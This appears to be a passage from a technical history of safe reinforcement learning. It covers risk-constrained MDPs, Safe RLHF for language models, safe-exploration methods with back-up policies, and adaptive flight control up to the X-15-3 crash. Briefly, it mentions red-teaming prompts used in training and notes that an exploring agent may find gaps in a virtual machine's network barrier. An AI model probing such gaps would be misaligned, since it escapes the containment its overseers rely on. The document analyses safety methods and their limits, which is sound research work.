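This policy obeys the constraint, yet it is certain to blow up the plant eventually, after 91 steps on average. The constraint allows this partly because of discounting, since an explosion at step 50 adds only about 0.005 to the total cost. But the limit would permit disasters even without discounting, because it applies to an average over many runs. Nine quiet runs and one explosion have an average cost of 0.1. García and Fernández similarly object that constrained criteria do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. The designer also has to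 find a limit that is neither too loose nor too strict.

Meeting a constraint only on average is acceptable when no single violation is a catastrophe. García and Fernández cite a system for deciding how to collect unpaid taxes, which Abe and colleagues put into use at the New York State tax department and described in 2010. Its constraints covered the law, business rules and the available resources.

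### A limit on the chance of an error

Geibel and Wysotzki wanted a limit that people could state as a probability. Someone first marks a set $\Phi$ of error states, such as an overflowing tank. The risk of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s$ is then

$$\rho^{\pi}(s) = \Pr(\text{the agent ever enters } \Phi \mid s_0 = s,\ \pi),$$

and the agent looks for the policy with the highest value whose risk is at most $\omega$. This is a constrained MDP with a cost of 1 for entering an error state and no discount on that cost, so an explosion counts as much at step 50 as at step 1.

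In the plant, always choosing high heat has a risk of 1, and so does the random mixture that satisfied the limit on discounted cost. If $\omega$ is 0.1 and the agent can keep track of time, it may use high heat for one step but must use low heat from then on, which gives a value of 10.1.

The definition needs a time limit to be useful for machines that run indefinitely. If low heat had even a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an explosion, every policy would eventually lead to one, and no policy would meet any risk limit below 1. Over a fixed period, the same risk would be negligible.

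The algorithm searches for a policy by maximizing a weighted sum of reward and risk, $\xi V^{\pi} - \rho^{\pi}$. It starts with $\xi = 0$, where only risk matters, to check whether any policy can meet the risk limit $\omega$. It then raises $\xi$ in small steps, giving reward more influence, until the risk exceeds $\omega$. Geibel and Wysotzki presented this as a heuristic that may not find the best policy.

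They tested it on a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column, which separates two substances. The column works best when the outflow from the tank stays at 0.8. Liquid enters the tank at a rate that varies at random around a known profile, high at first and then low. At each of 16 steps, the agent chooses one of 21 outflows between 0.55 and 1.05, and its reward is minus the squared difference from 0.8. The tank's level starts at 0.4, and any level outside the range 0.25 to 0.75 is an error state. If the agent held the outflow at 0.8 and the inflow followed its average profile exactly, the level would peak at 0.74, so a slightly larger inflow would push it over the limit.

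Li and colleagues had solved the same problem in 2002 by mathematical optimization. Their method fixes all the outflows in advance and relies on a linear model with normally distributed inflows. Geibel and Wysotzki trained one agent that also fixed its outflows in advance and another that observed the level at each step. They repeated the training ten times and tested each resulting policy in 1,000 runs. The figures are the average squared deviations from the ideal outflow, so lower is better:

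| Method | Up to 20 per cent risk allowed | Up to 10 per cent risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learning agent, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learning agent that observes the level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The agent that observed the level did best, but it had information that the other two lacked. With outflows fixed in advance, the learning agent did better than Li and colleagues under the looser limit and worse under the stricter one. Learning's main advantage was that it needed neither a linear model nor normally distributed inflows. Geibel and Wysotzki used this advantage in a harder version of the problem, where the concentrations of the two substances also had to stay within limits. The lowest risk their agent reached in that version was 6.2 per cent, so it could not have met a limit of 5 per cent.

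They also ran Neuneier and Mihatsch's algorithm on the tank with several settings of $\kappa$, and the agent held the outflow at 0.8 every time. The reward depends only on the outflow, and ending a run in an error adds no penalty. Holding the outflow at 0.8 therefore earns the best possible return, 0, in every run, whether or not the tank overflows. Because this return never varies, a method that measures risk by variation in the return treats the policy as free of risk.

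One weakness of the limit on errors is that the agent estimates the risk from experience, so it has to enter error states repeatedly before its estimate is accurate, as García and Fernández point out. This does no damage in a simulated tank. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledged that they could guarantee nothing before training and could only estimate the risk afterwards.

The criteria differ most when a disaster is rare. The next table shows the agent's choice in the plant for two probabilities of an explosion per step. The numbers in brackets are the value, cost or risk of always choosing high heat.

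| Criterion | One in ten | One in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | High heat (value 10.5) | High heat (value 19.8) |
| Worst return | Low heat (value 2) | Low heat (value 2) |
| Robust MDP, true chance up to 1.5 times the estimate | Low heat (value 8.5) | High heat (value 19.7) |
| Bad surprises weighted with $\kappa = 0.5$ | Low heat (value 6.2) | High heat (value 19.5) |
| Expected discounted cost of at most 0.1 | Mostly low heat (cost 0.53) | High heat (cost 0.01) |
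| Probability of an explosion of at most 0.1, same choice at every step | Low heat (risk 1) | Low heat (risk 1) |

None of these criteria would cover damage to a nearby river unless a designer added it to the rewards, the costs or the error states.

### The same limit in language models

Researchers later applied the constrained form to the training of chatbots. Developers commonly train a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how this training fits Altman's 1999 model. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the constraints exclude harmful language.

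*BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset of human judgements about safety, reports an early trial with an adjustable Lagrange multiplier taken from safe reinforcement learning. A few months later, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) developed the approach in full in *Safe RLHF*. They started from the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer, so a person who has to give a single ranking must combine the two considerations. Dai and colleagues instead had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They used the helpfulness judgements to train a reward model and the harmlessness judgements to train a cost model, which learned to give harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. An answer counted as harmless only if it posed no risk in any of 14 listed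 categories.

The constraint they wanted was that every answer $y$ to every prompt $x$ have a cost $C(y,x)$ of at most 0. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replaced it with a limit on the average:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(y,x)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[C(y,x)\bigr] + d \le 0$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the language model's parameters, and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. During training, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ in the same way as for the plant.

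Dai and colleagues applied the method in three successive rounds to Alpaca-7B, a small language model that gave both harmless and harmful answers. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added these to the training material. Human evaluators judged the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original. Dai and colleagues also reported that the method balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than a fixed weighting did.

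The averaged limit permits single harmful answers. It is weaker still in Safe RLHF, because a harmless answer has a negative cost and can make up for a harmful one, whereas a safe step in the plant has a cost of 0 and cannot make up for an explosion. Suppose three answers have a cost of −2 each and a fourth, seriously harmful one has a cost of 5. The average is −0.25, so with $d = 0.25$ the model meets its limit.

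Several later methods try to strengthen the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) states that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model satisfies its constraint, and aims to provide one that holds with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs and not only its average, so it could directly address the case of the fourth answer.

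Other work addresses computing requirements and theory. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF takes a lot of memory and computation because it trains three models: a reward model, a cost model, and the language model itself. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model produces its answer. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the theory to interactions with no fixed length, whereas most earlier analyses had assumed one.

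These results provide little evidence about the largest models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its version of the constraint on Pythia-70m, which has about a hundredth as many parameters as Alpaca-7B. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images, and reports a better balance of helpfulness and safety than competing methods. Its models also have about 7 billion parameters.

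A limit on the finished model also does not restrict what the model does during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy the algorithm runs during training to satisfy all the harm limits, including policies it tries only to gather information. The algorithm has to estimate how close it is to each limit from people's noisy yes-or-no judgements of whether an answer is safe.

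## Keeping an agent safe while it explores

An agent that learns only from experience may need many accidents to find out how dangerous an action is. Suppose each use of high heat in the chemical plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an explosion. An agent that used high heat 10,000 times would cause about ten explosions, and its estimate of the risk would typically still be off by about a third.

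An agent that has found a good policy is still dangerous if it keeps exploring. Many learning agents occasionally take a random action to avoid settling too early on a poor policy. If an agent in the plant prefers low heat but picks a setting at random in a tenth of its steps, it uses high heat in one step out of twenty. If high heat has a one-in-ten chance of causing an explosion, the plant explodes once every 200 steps on average.

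Safe exploration means learning by trial without entering states that cause serious harm. The agent needs some knowledge of the danger before encountering it, and people have to provide that knowledge. Between 1993 and 2008, researchers tried providing it as a map of the obstacles, a proof about energy, a teacher's demonstrations, and a controller already in use.

### Mixing two safe routes

Singh and colleagues started from a method for planning safe paths that one of them, Christopher Connolly, had published in 1992. A program gives every position on the robot's map a height, with the goal at the bottom. The heights solve Laplace's equation, which makes each one equal to the average of the heights around it. A point lower than all its neighbours could not equal their average, so a robot moving downhill cannot get stuck in a hollow before it reaches the goal.

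The treatment of the walls gives two versions of this landscape. In the Dirichlet version, the downhill direction at a wall points straight away from it. In the Neumann version, it runs parallel to the wall. Both lead to the goal, but neither gives the fastest route. The agent therefore learns how to mix them. In each state $s$ it chooses a number $k(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the robot follows

$$[1-k(s)]\,\pi_D(s) + k(s)\,\pi_N(s),$$

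where $\pi_D$ and $\pi_N$ are the Dirichlet and Neumann policies. At a wall, a mixture of "away" and "along" never points into the wall. In open space, a mixture can fail only if the two directions cancel exactly, which the program can check for. Every policy the agent can try is therefore safe, however badly it chooses $k$.

This guarantee holds only if the robot can change its velocity instantly. The simulated robot had a maximum acceleration, so at high speed it might not turn in time. Singh and colleagues acknowledged that the guarantee did not strictly hold for this robot and claimed only a lower risk.

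Singh and colleagues tested the method in the two rooms joined by a corridor and in a horseshoe-shaped corridor. In both, the learned mixture was faster than either pure policy. In the two rooms, the agent learned to follow the Neumann policy in the left-hand room and the Dirichlet policy in the right-hand one. In 100 trials it reached a level of performance that the agent using raw accelerations needed more than 20,000 trials to match. The agent using raw accelerations hit the walls more than 200 times, but its final solution was 6 per cent better. Singh and colleagues thought this loss was worth accepting in many problems, although they did not report how often the safer agent hit the walls.

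### Choices that all lead to the goal

Perkins and Barto wanted a guarantee that did not depend on how the agent learns. They treated the agent as a black box that might choose any permitted action, and designed the actions so that every choice makes progress. Let $L$ be a Lyapunov function that is positive everywhere outside a set of goal states. If every permitted action either reaches the goal set or lowers $L$ by at least a fixed amount $\Delta$, then from state $s$ the system reaches the goal set within

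$$\left\lceil \frac{L(s)}{\Delta} \right\rceil$$

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. The same reasoning gave the limit of twelve minutes for the thermostat.

Their main example is a pendulum that a motor must swing up from rest and balance upright. With $\theta$ for the angle from upright, $\dot\theta$ for the speed of rotation and $u$ for the motor's torque, the pendulum obeys $\ddot\theta = \sin\theta + u$. The motor's torque cannot exceed 0.225, while gravity's reaches 1, so the motor has to swing the pendulum back and forth until it has enough energy. That energy is

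$$E = 1 + \cos\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\dot\theta^2,$$

which is 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it stands upright at rest. Differentiating and substituting the equation of motion gives

$$\dot E = -\dot\theta\sin\theta + \dot\theta(\sin\theta + u) = \dot\theta u.$$

A push in the direction of motion therefore always adds energy. Perkins and Barto took $L = 2 - E$ and built two controllers that push with the motion, one at full strength and one at half. Both push less hard near positions where the motor and gravity would balance and the pendulum might stall. When the energy reaches 2, the motor switches off and the pendulum coasts to the top. The energy never exceeds 2, so the agent cannot make the pendulum swing violently fast while learning.

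Perkins and Barto compared this agent with three others that had progressively less help. Each agent learned over 20,000 trials, in 25 separate runs. After every learning trial, they tested the agent's current policy with exploration turned off. A trial ended after 900 seconds if the pendulum had not reached the goal.

| What the agent could choose | First ten tests that reached the goal | Mean time, first ten tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
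|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push with the motion, at full or half strength | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| The same, or full push in a fixed direction | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | Over 900 s |
| Only full push in a fixed direction | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s | Over 900 s |
| Full push in a fixed direction or a balancing controller, with no automatic switch-off | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s | Over 900 s |

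The second agent's results show that supplying safe actions is not enough if the agent may ignore them. It could keep choosing the same fixed push and send the pendulum round a cycle that never reached the goal. During learning, its random actions broke such cycles, and it finished every trial within 81 seconds. In tests, it took no random actions and sometimes ran out of time.

The constrained agent ended up about 12 per cent slower than the least constrained one. Near the end of a swing the pendulum moves slowly, so pushing with the motion adds little energy. It is faster to push against the motion there and turn the pendulum round quickly, but the constraint forbids this.

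A simulated robot arm with three joints gave a similar result, with a larger difference in the worst case. Without random disturbances, the constrained agent's worst test score was 2,412, on a scale that combined distance from the goal with effort and on which lower is better. The unconstrained agent's worst was 244,510, although by the end of training it had the better average, at 284 against 320. With random disturbances, the proof for the constrained agent shows only that the arm will reach the goal with probability 1, with no limit on how long it takes.

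The method required the equations of motion, and Perkins and Barto conceded that with those equations the agent does not strictly need to learn on the real machine, since it could practise in a simulator. They conjectured that the method would also work on a partly unknown machine if engineers could find one Lyapunov function for the whole class of machines it might belong to.

### Starting from a teacher

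Nobody had exact equations for the small autonomous helicopters that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng were working with at Stanford University. The best-known learning algorithms with guarantees, such as E³ by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, deliberately steer towards states the agent knows little about. On a helicopter, this could mean a crash. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent with a teacher can do without such deliberate exploration. Their algorithm works as follows:

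1. A teacher performs the task a number of times, and the program records every state and action.
2. The program fits a model of the system to all the data it has so far and computes the best policy for that model.
3. The agent tries the policy on the real system over a number of trials. If it does about as well as the teacher, learning stops.
4. Otherwise the program adds the data from the failed trials and goes back to the second step.

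If $U(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of a policy and $\pi_T$ is the teacher's policy, the algorithm ends, with probability at least $1-\delta$, with a policy $\pi$ such that

$$U(\pi) \ge U(\pi_T) - \alpha.$$

The designer chooses $\alpha$ and $\delta$. The teacher's demonstrations make the model accurate in the states the teacher usually visits, so the program can predict the teacher's performance correctly. It picks a different policy only if the model predicts that it will perform at least as well. If that policy then performs clearly worse in reality, the model must have been wrong about states the policy visited, and the failed trials supply data about those states. This can happen only a limited number of times.

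The teacher's demonstrations can be poor as long as they pass through the right states, because the proof requires only that the first model be accurate for at least one good policy.

The theorem limits the number of failed attempts but not the damage each one does. In the proof, a crash is a trial with a low reward, after which the next trial begins with an intact helicopter. The limit is also loose. For a problem with ten states, two actions and trials of ten steps that earn at most 1 point each, the published formula gives a figure of more than ten trillion demonstrations to come within 1 point of the teacher with 95 per cent probability. The formula is a sufficient condition, so far fewer might be enough, but an engineer could not use it to decide how many demonstrations to collect.

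Abbeel and Ng reported no experiment in the paper and based their case for safety on experience. Their first crash had happened when a human pilot, exploring the limits of flight, moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges until the rotor head broke apart in mid-air. None of the dozens of policies they had computed to perform as well as possible had ever jerked the helicopter about like that. This is a reasonable basis for preferring their method to E³, but a policy could still crash because the model is wrong.

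### A back-up policy for a gas turbine

Engineers at Siemens were considering reinforcement learning for machines already in production. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) asked how an agent could explore a gas turbine without damaging it. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber begins to hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine.

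In the simplified simulation, fuel $f$ lies between 0 and 1, and the agent can raise it by 0.05, lower it by 0.05 or leave it alone. The humming $h$ is then multiplied by $2f$, so it grows when $f$ is above 0.5 and shrinks when $f$ is below 0.5. The reward rises with fuel and falls with humming, and any reward below −1 counts as damage.

Dangerous states can look excellent in this simulation. Suppose the fuel is at 0.80 and the humming at 2.5, and the agent starts cutting fuel as fast as it can. The formulas of Hans and colleagues give the following sequence:

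| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 2.50 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 5.25 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 6.83 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 8.19 | −1.16 |

The damage comes at step 4, but nothing the agent does after step 0 can prevent it. Hans and colleagues therefore classified states by what can happen from them. They called a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding damage from there. A state is critical if a safe way out exists but at least one available action causes damage or leads to a supercritical state. All other states are safe. An agent that avoids only the actions that directly cause damage acts too late, so it has to avoid supercritical states as well.

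The agent relies on a back-up policy and a safety function. The back-up policy leads it from a critical state to a safe one. In an existing plant, the controller already in use can serve as the back-up policy if it acts safely, even if it wastes fuel or power. Before the agent tries a new action, the safety function estimates the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took the action and then handed control to the back-up policy. If the estimate is below −1, the agent does not take the action.

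If no suitable controller exists, the agent can learn a back-up policy from a teacher's data with the rule

$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\Bigl[r,\ \max_{a'} Q_{\min}(s',a')\Bigr].$$

This is close to Heger's worst-case rule, but it uses the worst single reward rather than the worst total. In a total, high output over many steps could mask one moment of damage.

Finally, the agent explores outwards in levels. It first tries every action that seems safe in the starting state, then does the same in the states it has reached, and so on. When it enters an unknown state where it cannot identify a safe action, the back-up policy returns it to a state it knows.

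Hans and colleagues tested the method once with a simple ready-made back-up controller and once with one learned from 324 recorded steps by a teacher. The agent caused no damage in either test and covered much of the area it could safely explore. The learned controller was worse, so the agent rejected some harmless actions and explored less. Even so, one of the two learning methods they applied afterwards found a policy with an average reward of 1.166, the best possible, from either set of data.

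The method's weak point is its safety function, which extrapolates from actions the agent has tried to ones it hasn't. A wrong estimate leads directly to damage. Hans and colleagues listed how to estimate the function's errors and how to handle systems with many variables among the open questions. They had not yet tried the method on a real plant. In a September 2008 patent application, Hans, Schneegass and colleagues nevertheless described it as usable for any technical system, in simulation and in real operation.

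They knew of only one earlier approach that explicitly covered exploration in dangerous environments, Abbeel and Ng's. They cited neither Singh and colleagues nor Perkins and Barto, so specialists in the subject were already overlooking part of this line of work.

| Method | Knowledge needed before learning | What the proof or design covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | A map of the obstacles and the goal | No collisions, if the robot can change velocity at once | Two simulated floor plans |
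| Perkins and Barto | Equations of motion and a Lyapunov function | The goal within a known time, for any choice the agent makes | Simulated pendulum and arm |
| Abbeel and Ng | Demonstrations that visit the right states | Final performance and number of attempts | A proof, and experience with helicopters |
| Hans and colleagues | A safe starting state, and a safe controller or teacher | No damage, if the safety function is accurate | One simulated turbine |

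### Being able to get home

Abbeel returned to the problem at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) pointed out that most guarantees for exploration assume an ergodic environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. This assumption fails if a helicopter can crash or a skier can go down into a valley with no lift.

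They turned the assumption into a requirement. The agent explores with a policy $\pi_o$ from a home state $s_0$, and at some random time $T$ its operators recall it. The exploration policy is safe at level $\delta$ if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{the agent gets back to } s_0 \mid \pi_o \text{ until } T,\ \text{then } \pi_r\bigr) \ge \delta.$$

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings. A designer no longer has to mark the dangerous states, because any state the agent cannot return from is dangerous by definition.

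Moldovan and Abbeel also showed why simpler definitions of safety fail. States and actions can't just be sorted into safe and unsafe ones, because whether an action is safe can depend on how many times the agent takes it. Suppose a rover has a one-in-ten chance of getting trapped each time it crosses a slope. Its chance of getting home is 0.81 if it makes one trip out and back, and 0.66 if it makes two. If the required chance is 0.8, the rover may make one trip but not two.

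Another shortcut is to plan with the average of all the possibilities. They criticized Hans and colleagues for judging safety by the best estimate of what an action does while ignoring how uncertain that estimate is. Suppose a rover can get home only by climbing a ramp. The ramp is either firm, so every attempt succeeds, or loose, so every attempt fails. If both are equally likely, each attempt succeeds half the time in the averaged model, and a rover that keeps trying is certain to get up eventually. In reality, it has an even chance of being stuck for good.

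Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore used a stricter condition that is easier to compute. Their algorithm plans with the averaged model but subtracts a penalty wherever the outcome of a move is uncertain, so the true chance of getting home is at least as high as the calculated one. In a simple grid world, the algorithm overestimated the chance of getting stuck by a factor of two.

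They also simulated a rover on a map of a real area of Mars, 2 kilometres by 1, made from satellite measurements. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. The figures show how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed in 15,000 steps:

| Required chance of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
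| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon drove into a crater and could not get out. A rover that required a 0.98 chance of return but calculated it from the averaged model learned just as little. Keeping the rover safe therefore did not reduce exploration here, although it took more computing time, about 6 seconds per step at the 0.98 level against 1.6 without the requirement. Among the safe rovers there was still the usual trade-off between safety and exploration, and the one that learned most accepted up to a 0.3 chance of not returning.

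Reversibility requires only that the agent can return to its home state. If the description of that state leaves out the surroundings, a rover that crushes an instrument and then drives home has met the requirement. Measures of side effects based on which states an agent can still reach have a similar gap.

### Safe exploration in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers looked for ways to reduce the computation and handle larger problems. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) still requires that the agent be able to return, but needs less computation. Its agent starts from states and actions known to be safe and assumes that danger changes smoothly, so it can judge a neighbouring state before entering it. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied Lyapunov functions to constrained MDPs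 to keep an agent safe during and after training. Robotics researchers also developed safety layers, which replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) notes that one such method assumes full knowledge of the constraints.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that methods with proofs still often fail to scale to complex tasks, while methods that scale typically fail to keep the agent safe throughout learning. Their algorithm, SOOPER, tries to combine proofs with scalability, and its central idea is a back-up policy.

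SOOPER works with a budget $d$ for harm in each episode. Before the agent takes an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the program checks whether

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q(s_t, a_t) < d.$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far, and $Q$ is a cautious estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the action and then follows the back-up policy. The estimate includes extra cost wherever the agent's model of the world is uncertain. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has used 4, and discounting is negligible. If $Q$ is 5, the agent may take the action. If uncertainty raises $Q$ to 7, the back-up policy takes over.

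The agent looks for better policies inside its own learned model, where mistakes do no damage. A simulated run ends as soon as the back-up policy would have to step in, and the agent receives only a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would collect. It therefore learns to stay within the limit whenever doing so brings more reward. On two standard sets of simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues found that SOOPER was safer and performed better than competing methods. They also tested it on real hardware.

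They prove that the agent keeps to its budget in every episode with high probability. But the budget limits expected cost, so a rare disaster can still fit within it. The proof also assumes that engineers already have a back-up policy that is safe under every model they consider possible, and that they know how sharply the system's behaviour, rewards and costs can change from one state to the next. So the knowledge engineers need has changed less than the algorithms have. The main gain is that engineers can train the back-up policy in an imperfect simulator or on a small set of recorded data, as Hans and colleagues had begun to do with their 324 steps.

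The influence of this earlier work is easy to miss. The earliest safe exploration method in Wendl and colleagues' review of related work is Moldovan and Abbeel's, but *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) does cite the turbine paper.

These assumptions suit robots much better than agents that learn by running commands on a live computer system. A small change in a motor's torque usually has a small effect. On a Unix machine, "rm -r ~/tmp" deletes one folder of temporary files, but adding a space after the "~" makes it delete everything in the user's home folder. An agent that judged an untried command by its resemblance to a harmless one would have no protection against this mistake.

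Some actions are easier to reverse on a computer than on Mars. Engineers can run the agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can restore from a saved copy after every trial. Inside it, the agent can delete anything and learn from the result. But restoring the copy doesn't recall an email, cancel a payment or withdraw a program that other people have already downloaded. The protection therefore depends on the barrier between the virtual machine and the network, and an agent that explores freely may find gaps in it.

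A back-up policy is harder to define, because simply stopping the agent can do damage. If it stops halfway through moving a database, the data may be unusable. Someone has to know in advance where the agent can safely stop, which commands have effects outside the machine, and whether the saved copies work. Weld and Etzioni's softbot needed much the same information before it could delete a file.

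## Adaptive controllers and the assumptions behind their stability proofs

Perkins and Barto needed a machine's equations of motion before their agent could learn safely. Since the 1950s, control engineers had been working on machines whose equations they knew only in outline. They developed the adaptive controller, which adjusts its own parameters to suit the machine while running it. They wanted it mainly for aircraft. Tilting a tail surface by five degrees has a strong effect at high speed in dense air and almost none at the edge of space. Damage, burnt fuel or a new load under a wing also changes the response. Without adaptation, engineers must either choose one compromise setting or work out a separate setting for every speed and height beforehand.

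A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) begins with the MIT rule, an early method for adjusting a controller's parameters, and goes on to designs based on Lyapunov functions. These designs came with a proof that learning would not make the machine unstable.

### Following a reference model

The simplest case has one quantity to control, such as an aircraft's rate of roll. Call it $y$, and let $u$ be the controller's output. The machine obeys

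$$\dot y = a y + b u,$$

where the dot means rate of change. The engineer does not know $a$ or $b$, only that $b$ is positive. She wants the machine to respond to a command $r$ as a reference model of her own choosing would:

$$\dot y_m = -a_m y_m + b_m r, \qquad a_m > 0.$$

The control law is $u = k_r r - k_y y$, with two adjustable gains. If she knew $a$ and $b$, she could set the gains to

$$k_y^* = \frac{a + a_m}{b}, \qquad k_r^* = \frac{b_m}{b},$$

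and the machine would then obey the same equation as the model. With $a = -1$, $b = 2$ and $a_m = b_m = 3$, for example, the ideal gains are 1 and 1.5.

Since she doesn't know them, the controller starts from a guess and corrects it using the tracking error $e = y - y_m$:

$$\dot k_y = \gamma e y, \qquad \dot k_r = -\gamma e r.$$

The positive number $\gamma$ sets the speed of learning. If $y$ is positive and above the model's value, $k_y$ rises, which pulls $y$ down.

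To prove that this works, let $\phi_y = k_y - k_y^*$ and $\phi_r = k_r - k_r^*$ be the distances from the ideal gains. Subtracting the model's equation from the machine's gives

$$\dot e = -a_m e + b\,(\phi_r r - \phi_y y).$$

The Lyapunov function combines the tracking error with the errors in the gains:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2} e^2 + \frac{b}{2\gamma}\left(\phi_y^2 + \phi_r^2\right).$$

When we differentiate $V$, the first part contributes $b e(\phi_r r - \phi_y y)$ and the update rules contribute exactly the opposite. Only one term remains:

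$$\dot V = -a_m e^2.$$

So $V$ never rises, and both the error and the gains stay bounded. The integral of $e^2$ over all time is at most $V(0)/a_m$, so the error cannot stay large. If the command is bounded, the error also cannot change arbitrarily fast, so it cannot keep returning in ever shorter spikes and must go to zero. This last step is known as Barbalat's lemma.

However, the gains need not reach their ideal values. With a constant command in the example above, any pair of gains with $k_r = k_y + 0.5$ makes the error zero in the long run, so 10 and 10.5 work as well as 1 and 1.5. The controller can distinguish these pairs only if the command varies enough, a condition engineers call persistent excitation.

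The proof uses six assumptions:

- The rate of change of $y$ depends only on the present $y$ and $u$. Otherwise the equation for $\dot e$ has extra terms.
- $a$ and $b$ are constant. If they change, so do the ideal gains, and $V$ may rise.
- The engineer knows the sign of $b$. With the wrong sign, the terms add up instead of cancelling.
- Nothing disturbs the machine or its sensors. A disturbance $d$ in the machine's equation adds $e d$ to $\dot V$, which can outweigh $-a_m e^2$ when the error is small.
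- The machine carries out $u$ in full, however large it is and however fast it changes.
- The command stays within fixed limits.

### The X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane released from a B-52 bomber at about 45,000 feet. It could reach six times the speed of sound and heights above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air for its control surfaces to act on. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96.

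The MH-96 had no stability proof, and it worked more simply than the controller above. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it compared the aircraft's rotation with that of a reference model and multiplied the difference by a gain. A gain changer raised this gain until the controls began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then kept the oscillation below a preset level. Engineers therefore did not need accurate aerodynamic data in advance. The controller flew 65 times. NASA considered it better than the fixed-gain systems in the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere, because it damped unwanted motions earlier during re-entry.

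The gain changer used only one signal, the oscillation, to detect that the gain was too high. At high altitude it raised the gain to its maximum, and slack in the mechanical controls kept it there too long during descent. Even a modest command could then require the tail surfaces to move faster than they were able to. Large, slow signals saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation, so the gain changer raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and on two flights pitch control used up all their movement, so the pilot briefly lost roll control.

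On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up in flight and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the motor of an experiment in the wing-tip pod began arcing one minute after release and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights and the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. The aircraft was slowly turning sideways, but ground controllers, whose own data had become erratic, told him he was in good shape. Adams was using an instrument with two display modes, and the evidence suggests he steered as if it were in the other mode.

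Just under four minutes after release, he reported that he was in a spin. Half a minute later, the aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Within seven seconds, the MH-96 was driving the control surfaces back and forth to the limits of their travel, at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

NASA's 1971 account attributes the break-up to the loss of damping and control once the system had saturated. Barshi and colleagues attribute it to the loads from the oscillating surfaces. They also conclude that the arcing motor set off the accident and that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it. In their view, Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation by switching off the MH-96, as he was supposed to do when he took manual control. The adaptive controller didn't cause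 the spin, but it prevented recovery after the spin ended. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

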